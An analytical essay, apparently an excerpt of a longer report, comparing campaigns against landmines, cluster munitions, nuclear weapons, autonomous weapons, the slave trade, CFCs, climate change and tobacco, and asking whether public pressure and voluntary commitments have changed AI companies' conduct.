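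For many years the United States behaved almost like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it made no new antipersonnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, transferred none until 2024, and gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. Bower traces in *Entrapping Gulliver* how campaigners and sympathetic American politicians drew officials into a long argument about the harm mines do. Each administration made a further concession to try to reduce the criticism, and in 2014 President Obama adopted almost the whole ban, with an exception for Korea.

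Stigma probably explains some of this restraint, but not all of it. Congress imposed the American moratorium on exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty could not have influenced it, though the campaign may have. American forces also spent most of these years fighting insurgents, with control of the air and little need for minefields, so they gave up less by forgoing mines than an army expecting an invasion would have.

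American policy changed when mines became more useful. In November 2024 President Biden announced that the United States would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was struggling to hold back Russian infantry. His administration called this a limited exception, which suggests it still felt a need to justify the decision. The next administration showed less concern. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that removes the geographical limits on American use and lets senior commanders decide when to lay self-deactivating mines.

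The stigma against mines seems to have affected Russia much less. ICBL-CMC finds that Russian forces have used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021. In 2024 Russia cast the only vote against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty.

China's record is closer to the American one. It limited its exports in 1996 and usually votes for the UN resolution. ICBL-CMC does not know of any current Chinese production, but keeps China on its list of producers because the government has never promised to stop for good. China has fought no major war since the treaty, so nobody knows whether it would show the same restraint in one.

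How countries vote at the UN is a poor guide to how they act. Support for the annual resolution on the mine ban rose from 142 countries in 1997 to 173 in 2024. Myanmar has voted for it since 2022, while its army has been laying more mines than before.

The number of victims is also rising. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. The rise does not mean that the ban has had no effect, because the total includes people hurt by other unexploded weapons and by homemade mines, which armed groups lay regardless of treaties. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes about half of the total to Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the war. But manufactured antipersonnel mines, the kind the treaty was most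 likely to eliminate, caused three times as many casualties in 2024 as in 2020.

### Why Russia's neighbours left

No country had withdrawn from the Ottawa Treaty before 2025, when five did so within a few months. All five are NATO members that border Russia.

According to ICBL-CMC, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawals take effect after six months, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

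The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended the move in March 2025. They wrote that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed the freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for one.

Their armed forces had recently seen no need to leave. Latvia's military advised against leaving in January 2024, and its commander said on television that "far more efficient and modern weapon systems" existed. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. Both commanders had already seen how mines were affecting the war in Ukraine. By March 2025, however, Donald Trump had returned to office and cast doubt on American protection for Europe. This may well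 have influenced the four ministers, although they gave Russia and Belarus as their reasons.

There is also a military argument for mines. Delval and Rogers (2026) point out in *Legality and Reality* that dense Russian minefields, part of a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Mines slow an attacker and force it into places where artillery can hit it. Announcing that it may lay mines could also help a country deter an invasion, even if it never lays them.

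Delval and Rogers add a legal reason for leaving before a war starts. Under Article 20 of the treaty, a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a country at war stays bound until the war ends. This applies to Ukraine, a member since 2005. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move that December. Article 20 was supposed to keep countries from abandoning the ban during a war, but it gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave before they were attacked, while they still lawfully could.

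Stigma did little to stop the five states from leaving the treaty. At least 22 member governments expressed concern, more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a joint warning, but no ally punished the five. Canada, which had launched the treaty and now leads a NATO force in Latvia, expressed regret but blamed Russia. All five had voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines before they left, so they almost certainly knew about the norm.

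The withdrawals fit the assurance game. Each of these countries had accepted the ban when an attack seemed unlikely (Finland and Poland as late as 2012), and reconsidered when a neighbour that had never joined used mines on a huge scale. Fear of Russia doesn't fully explain the withdrawals, because Norway also borders Russia but stayed in and criticised them. Norway had less to gain from leaving, since its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, and leaving would have been more embarrassing because it had hosted the negotiations in 1997.

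So far the damage to the treaty is mostly limited to countries near the war. The five countries that withdrew followed the legal procedure, gave their reasons and promised to respect the other laws of war, and the Baltic states plan to lay mines only if fighting begins. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands have joined recently, and the treaty now has 162 members. But the number of countries that make mines had been falling for decades, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland have now said they will start making them.

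### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Campaigners followed the Ottawa model closely. When CCW member states would not agree to negotiate a ban in 2006, Norway started talks outside the CCW. More than 100 countries eventually joined the resulting 2008 convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

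The results were similar too. American forces largely stopped using cluster munitions after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop, citing the political climate among its reasons. But when Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023, President Biden sent it cluster munitions from American stocks. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

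### The nuclear ban treaty

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of this strategy, because the governments that have them see them as the basis of their security. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to make, possess, use or threaten to use these weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) had worked for the treaty since 2007 and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. More than 70 countries have joined, but they include none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons and no member of NATO.

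The treaty has therefore not led to the dismantling of any warheads. Its supporters reply that it works indirectly, and their best-known evidence is divestment. In January 2018 ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund and one of the largest in the world, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons and referred to changes in international opinion. Banks and other funds have adopted similar policies.

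It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to divestment. Norway's state investment fund began to exclude companies that make parts for nuclear weapons in 2006, eleven years before the treaty existed. Divestment also has little effect on the weapons. Governments buy nuclear missiles with tax money, and when a pension fund sells its shares in the manufacturer, another investor buys them. The company would suffer only if so many investors refused its shares and bonds that it had to pay much more for capital, and even then it could pass the cost on to the government.

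Supporters also point to changes in what governments say. In June 2022, after Russia had hinted that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia, China and the United States, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty may have helped to spread this language, but the war gave governments a strong reason to adopt it, and China and India had told Moscow they opposed nuclear use. In 2024, Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

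A third argument is that the nuclear powers would not have fought the treaty so hard if it were harmless. The United States urged its allies to vote against negotiations in 2016, and in 2020 it asked countries that had ratified to change their minds. This shows that American officials disliked the treaty and feared that it would divide their alliances, but not that they were any closer to giving up weapons.

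Many NATO governments raise a more serious objection, which is that campaigners can put pressure on parliaments, banks and voters in Western countries but have hardly any influence on Russia, China or North Korea. Any disarmament the treaty produced might therefore be one-sided. ICAN's supporters answer that norms take generations to work and that the treaty is less than ten years old. They could be right, but nobody can test the claim yet, and the world's stock of warheads has begun to grow again.

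### Killer robots at the UN

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners who had worked on landmines and cluster munitions helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. They wanted a ban before armies came to depend on such weapons. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the subject, and those discussions continue.

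The talks produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Outside the CCW, support for stronger rules grew quickly. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026, and the Pope and the Red Cross supported legal limits.

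The US government has long argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Russia also sees no need for a new treaty and has insisted on keeping the subject in the CCW, where it can block any decision.

Before the members met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to preserve human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

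The meeting ended in a compromise before dawn on 21 November. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 members had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, so it could be a new protocol to the CCW or a set of principles that governments may ignore.

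In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a significant achievement, though she admits that others might view it less favorably. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Prize, describes it as "pushing the can down the road". On the scale used here, it is a procedural result, but it goes further than what the CCW had agreed before because the members now have a text to write and a date to finish it.

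Campaigners now face the choice Axworthy faced in 1996. If they stay in the CCW, Russia or the United States can veto any strict rules in 2028. If they leave, about 100 governments could probably agree on a strong treaty fairly soon, but it would not bind the main producers. Its effect would depend on stigma, which has worked least well on armies that are at war or expect to be, the same armies that have the most interest in autonomous weapons. A separate treaty might still discourage exports and keep the weapons out of other countries' arsenals, as the Ottawa Treaty did with mines.

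### Why blinding lasers were easier

The CCW once produced a ban that the major powers accepted before the weapon was in wide use. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the Red Cross had been raising the subject since the 1980s. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of several American laser programmes, and that year a Chinese state company was offering a portable blinding laser at arms fairs. The Pentagon changed its policy that September and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards. China and Russia eventually joined the protocol, as did the United States in 2009.

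This was a real concession, since both the United States and China had working devices, but it was a small one, because a soldier with a rifle could already do most of what a blinding laser could do. The protocol also covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors. The protocol exempts blindness that these lasers cause by accident.

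Governments also had a selfish reason to agree. Blinding lasers looked likely to become cheap and portable, so a country that introduced them could expect others to use them against its own soldiers and pilots. Permanent blindness is easy to imagine and horrifies people, including soldiers. No army had built its plans around the weapon, and no large industry depended on it.

Autonomous weapons are different in almost all these respects. Governments still disagree about how to define them. A software change may be enough to let a drone fire without a person's approval, so an inspector could learn little by looking at the drone. Autonomy also offers large advantages. An autonomous drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can send out many at once. Campaigners still have some time, though. According to ABC News, activists say armed drones have already struck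 targets independently in a few conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely.

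## When have campaigns moved governments and industries at an economic cost?

Weapons bans have lasted best where armies had little use for the weapon. Campaigns against a profitable trade face a similar difficulty, because a country that gives up the trade may lose the business to competitors. Britain took that risk when it banned its slave trade in 1807, and it then spent sixty years trying to end the trade by other countries.

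### Britain and the slave trade

When Parliament banned the slave trade, slaves in British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar, and British ships had recently carried about half of all slaves taken across the Atlantic. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in those colonies. Meanwhile the government used naval patrols, treaties, bribes and threats to stop other countries' slave traders, until Cuba, the last large importer, enforced a ban in 1867.

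Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, many to disease off West Africa. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

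They reached the figure by estimating each kind of loss separately and averaging it over the sixty years.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
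| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, although Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78. The gap equals the figure for West African exports, so they may have treated those as part of the slave trade. More importantly, the government's spending on suppression and compensation came to only 0.14 per cent. Most of the rest is income Britain would have earned if it had carried on, and that estimate depends on assumptions about how the trade and the colonies would have grown.

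Even if those assumptions are wrong, Britain lost a great deal of business. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. The British public knew the policy was expensive because its opponents repeatedly told them. Compensation for the slave owners in 1833 came to £20 million, which officials expected to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years.

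Kaufmann and Pape attribute this willingness to pay mainly to domestic politics. The movement's core came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the established Church. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils, along with a corrupt Church and aristocracy at home, and feared that God would punish England for tolerating it. In 1791 and 1792 the abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, a number equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men.

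Only about thirty members of the House of Commons supported abolition out of religious conviction. They won through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll", in which a major party adopts the activists' policy for reasons of its own. In 1807, conservatives who refused to widen the vote could support abolition to show that they listened to the public. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters and often decided which party won. The Whigs, who had won with the Dissenters' help, freed the colonial slaves in 1833.

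Timing mattered as well. The Commons passed a bill against the slave trade in 1792, but the Lords shelved it, and the French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform for more than a decade. Allies abroad didn't help the movement, and its French connections harmed it by making abolition look revolutionary. This is a problem for theories that attribute moral progress to cross-border campaigns.

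The main challenge to this account came from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that the sugar islands were already in decline and that ending slavery served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up little. Kaufmann and Pape regard the argument as discredited because sugar production reached a record in 1805 and Britain's share of it was rising. The historian David Beck Ryden has revived part of the argument, pointing to a glut of sugar that was hurting planters shortly before 1807. The glut might explain why Parliament acted that year, but not why Britain kept paying for another sixty years.

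The patrols' effect is also in some doubt. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), but reduced the trade only modestly. Ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The large fall came when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, passed its own law against the trade in 1850. Brazil acted under heavy British pressure, including a short war that year, so Britain deserves some of the credit. But Britain would have achieved far less by giving up its own trade if it had not also had the world's strongest navy.

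The British public's willingness to pay was also limited. From 1835 Britain taxed slave-grown sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament ended the difference in 1846, though it kept the patrols against the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape know of no other clear case in which a state paid so much for a moral cause abroad, so it is hard to tell which features of the British case were necessary and which were luck.

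### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine speeds up reactions that turn ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Because the ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer. Nobody had observed the layer thinning when Molina and Rowland published their proposal.

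American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, as Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1975, the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC aerosols. Giving up spray cans was an easy sacrifice because few people depended on them, but the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use.

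DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted. One of its executives told the Senate that the theory was "purely speculative", and the company warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It asked for a delay of two or three years for research, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger.

By the early 1980s the campaign had stalled. New studies predicted a loss of 2 to 4 per cent of the ozone layer instead of 10 to 15 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. European governments had never followed the American ban, partly because their public was less worried and partly to protect producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and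 foam soon outweighed the reduction from spray cans.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The "hole" alarmed the public at once, although scientists argued about its cause until aircraft measurements in 1987 pointed to chlorine.

American companies also faced a legal threat. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs, and the agency settled by promising a decision on domestic production by 1986. The NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this helped to produce a treaty, because the Reagan administration did not want American companies to face restrictions that their foreign competitors escaped. The NRDC has an interest in crediting its own lawsuit, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont's environmental manager also thought strict American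 rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

In September 1986 DuPont backed an international limit on CFC production. Governments met in Montreal a year later to negotiate one. The United States had been seeking a 95 per cent cut and the European Community a freeze, and the governments settled on halving CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

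The Montreal Protocol dealt with the risk that CFC production would move to countries outside it. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would lose most of its export market, and more of it each time another country joined. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and help from a fund whose initial size Sunstein puts at $400 million. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once they could expect money from the fund.

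Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully in the 2060s.

### Scientists, profits and the national interest

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) gives most of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who persuaded some other officials and took over some of the channels through which governments make decisions. The chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina and Rowland as well as Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick, a senior State Department official. Haas argues that by influencing the United States and DuPont, this community changed the conditions under which other governments and companies had to decide.

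Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's profits. After the aerosol ban, American producers had too many factories and could not raise prices, so CFCs made them little money. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. The company insisted that it simply followed the science, and one executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years by then.

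Sunstein starts from the interests of the United States as a whole. He compares official American estimates for the Montreal Protocol with a well-known economic analysis of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefits if only the United States complies | 1,373 | About 0 |
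| Costs | 21 | 325 |

On these figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. The US government had no reason to cheat and did not need to trust anyone, so this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. The government still wanted a treaty because other countries' cuts would more than double the benefit.

Sunstein's argument does not really conflict with Haas's. Nearly all of the $3,575 billion is the value of preventing illness and death, including more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Without atmospheric chemists, the government would not have known it had an interest in preventing them. The estimate could be far too high, because it depends on events more than a century away and on how much weight economists give them. But even a hundredth of the estimated benefits would have exceeded the costs.

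Haas is harder to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe, because both explain the same decision by DuPont. Profit alone does not explain why the company changed its mind in 1986, because CFCs had been a poor business for a decade and DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the 1970s. The discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation were new. DuPont's scientists also studied the evidence that summer and concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. One of them, Mack McFarland, later sat on the panel whose findings led to the 1988 announcement.

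The science does not explain everything either, since European producers had the same research and resisted for longer. They still had a large aerosol market to lose, and they suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes. Most likely, scientists and campaigners made regulation seem unavoidable, and the prospect of a new market persuaded DuPont to support it.

Commercial interest also helps explain why governments could tighten the protocol so quickly. Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that governments relied on industry to tell them how fast they could move. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Some customers, such as electronics manufacturers, did not wait for DuPont's substitutes. They found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesign the process so that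 the boards needed no cleaning.

Ozone was therefore an easier case than the slave trade. Companies gave up a valuable product, but the main producers expected to profit from its replacement, and the United States expected benefits worth 170 times the cost. The campaigners' most important achievement may have been winning rules in the United States first. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of those rules, which gave them a reason to want the same rules for everyone.

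### Why climate campaigns have achieved less

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, even though climate scientists are much better organised than the ozone researchers were and the public movement is larger. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and thousands of scientists have since contributed to its assessments. Organisers counted more than six million people at climate strikes in September 2019, whereas the ozone campaign never held mass street protests.

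In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2012 but left developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified it.

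The numbers in the table help to explain the vote, but they are not evidence that climate change is harmless. The estimated benefit was small mainly because the treaty covered too few emissions to reduce warming by more than a few hundredths of a degree by 2100. Other economists expected much greater harm from climate change. The estimated cost to the United States also ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emissions permits. Sunstein claims only that American politicians at the time saw Kyoto as a bad bargain.

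Some countries that ratified the Kyoto Protocol gave up less than they seemed to. Russia promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, although its economic collapse had already cut them by 30 per cent. Canada promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2003 its emissions had risen by 24 per cent. The protocol had no trade penalties, so countries risked little by missing their targets.

Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and fewer than half a dozen large companies made most of them, whereas fossil fuels run power stations, vehicles, heating and heavy industry. Magraw (2008) argues that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures are needed to address it. Chemical companies such as DuPont could develop substitutes for CFCs in their own laboratories,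 but oil and coal companies had no equivalent. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that the costs of dealing with climate change would fall on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely, which gives those industries more reason to organise than the people who benefit.

The lack of substitutes is less of a problem now. Electricity from new solar plants costs about 90 per cent less than in 2010, partly because governments such as Germany's, which had Green ministers, subsidised panels when they were still expensive. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. Campaigners who helped win those early subsidies may have changed other countries' choices more than those who demanded sacrifices, because cheap solar power appeals even to governments that do not care about the climate.

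American policy has swung back and forth. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the government to leave the IPCC and the 1992 UN climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement rests. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the exit from the convention is due in 2027. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and had stayed in it through five earlier presidencies.

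The United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, but Democratic politicians attended and promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). The conference achieved little. Its final text did not mention fossil fuels, and dozens of countries objected (PBS News, 2026, *Experts say failed climate talks could worsen inequality, but progress not stalled*).

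### Tobacco and the manufacture of doubt

An industry may be able to prolong a scientific argument that it cannot win. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that there was proof and promised to pay for research. For decades they funded scientists and publicised whatever uncertainty remained. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the strategy.

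Tobacco companies told juries that the science was unsettled and that smokers had chosen to take the risk. These arguments worked well, and until the mid-1990s no smoker had won damages that survived an appeal. The companies' position weakened in 1994, when someone leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files. The files showed that its executives had privately accepted decades earlier that nicotine was addictive. State governments also began to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies could not blame the states for smokers' choices, and Minnesota's lawyers forced them to hand over millions more pages.

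In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and close the research council that had helped to spread doubt. They passed much of the cost on to smokers by raising prices, which also led some people to quit. American smoking rates had been falling since the 1960s, so the lawsuits did not cause the whole decline. The companies' internal documents had a more lasting effect. A federal judge relied on them in 2006 to rule that the companies had deceived the public for fifty years, and historians can now see what executives knew while denying it.

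### Conditions for success

Each successful campaign had a powerful ally with its own reason to help. British conservatives wanted to look responsive, DuPont wanted a market for its substitutes, and American states wanted their medical costs back. These allies did not have to share the campaigners' motives, but the campaigners had to make the old position uncomfortable enough that the allies looked for another. The pressure came from petitions in Britain, from falling sales and the threat of regulation in the case of CFCs, and from lawsuits in the case of tobacco. Oil and coal companies have faced similar pressure, but few have had an equally profitable alternative.

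Campaigners also tended to win at home before they won abroad. Parliament banned the British slave trade long before Brazil or Cuba acted, and the American aerosol ban came nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Britain then used its navy to bring in the countries that held out, while the United States and its partners used trade restrictions and money. Kyoto's supporters had no comparable way to press the United States or China.

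Other helpful conditions each appeared in only one case. The abolitionists had a large religious movement that would accept heavy losses to save the nation from divine punishment. In the ozone case, the leading state expected to gain even if it acted alone, and the main producer could make and sell the replacement. In the tobacco case, courts opened the industry's private files.

Scientific agreement did not consistently determine whether campaigns succeeded. The abolitionists hardly needed it, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Climate scientists have had a broad consensus for decades, but it has not kept the United States in the Paris Agreement.

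## Have alliances changed what AI companies do?

DuPont and the tobacco companies are well known partly because they gave way, so they are weak evidence of how often pressure on companies works. In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined some 340 protests against American companies, all reported by the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price around the protest with the price expected from the wider market's movements. The typical loss was small, up to about 1 per cent. It was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when it got more coverage. Companies that had already received heavy newspaper coverage lost less, perhaps because investors had other information about them.

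King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examines corporate concessions to boycotts that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Roughly a quarter of the boycotts won at least part of what the boycotters wanted. A company was more likely to concede when coverage was heavy and when its sales or reputation was already declining.

Both samples leave out protests that no major newspaper covered, and those probably failed more often. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, which may have little to do with how the company later behaves, and a concession may be only a promise.

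Frontier AI companies differ from the companies in these samples. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no publicly traded shares, so a protest could not lower their share price overnight. Google, Microsoft and Meta are listed but earn most of their money from other products. But AI researchers are scarce, so the threat of resignations may worry these companies more than a fall in share price worries an ordinary company. There are too few cases to test this properly.

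### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

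Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers on AI's social effects thought it distracted people from harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent computer scientists, opposed a pause because they thought it would hold back useful research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, thought six months was far too short.

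No leading company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 in November, and Google released Gemini in December. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

The letter did get attention. In May the White House summoned the leading chief executives, and several of them signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held the first summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT was already famous and GPT-4 had startled many people, so politicians would probably have taken up the subject that year anyway.

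### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed in 2024, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

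Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched what the 16 companies had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that each had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 scored zero.

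A zero in this audit means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores therefore probably understate what companies did. They also cannot show that a company acted because of its promise. OpenAI, for instance, had already paid outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

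At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework describing the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published by then against 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

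Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and some weakened their commitments in later versions. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company could be more or less careful in practice.

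Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the chief executive reject the advice of the company's own safety group. They also conclude that the framework demands no safety measures. This second criticism is weaker and less specific, because by their reasoning hardly any policy that a company can rewrite or ignore would count as a demand.

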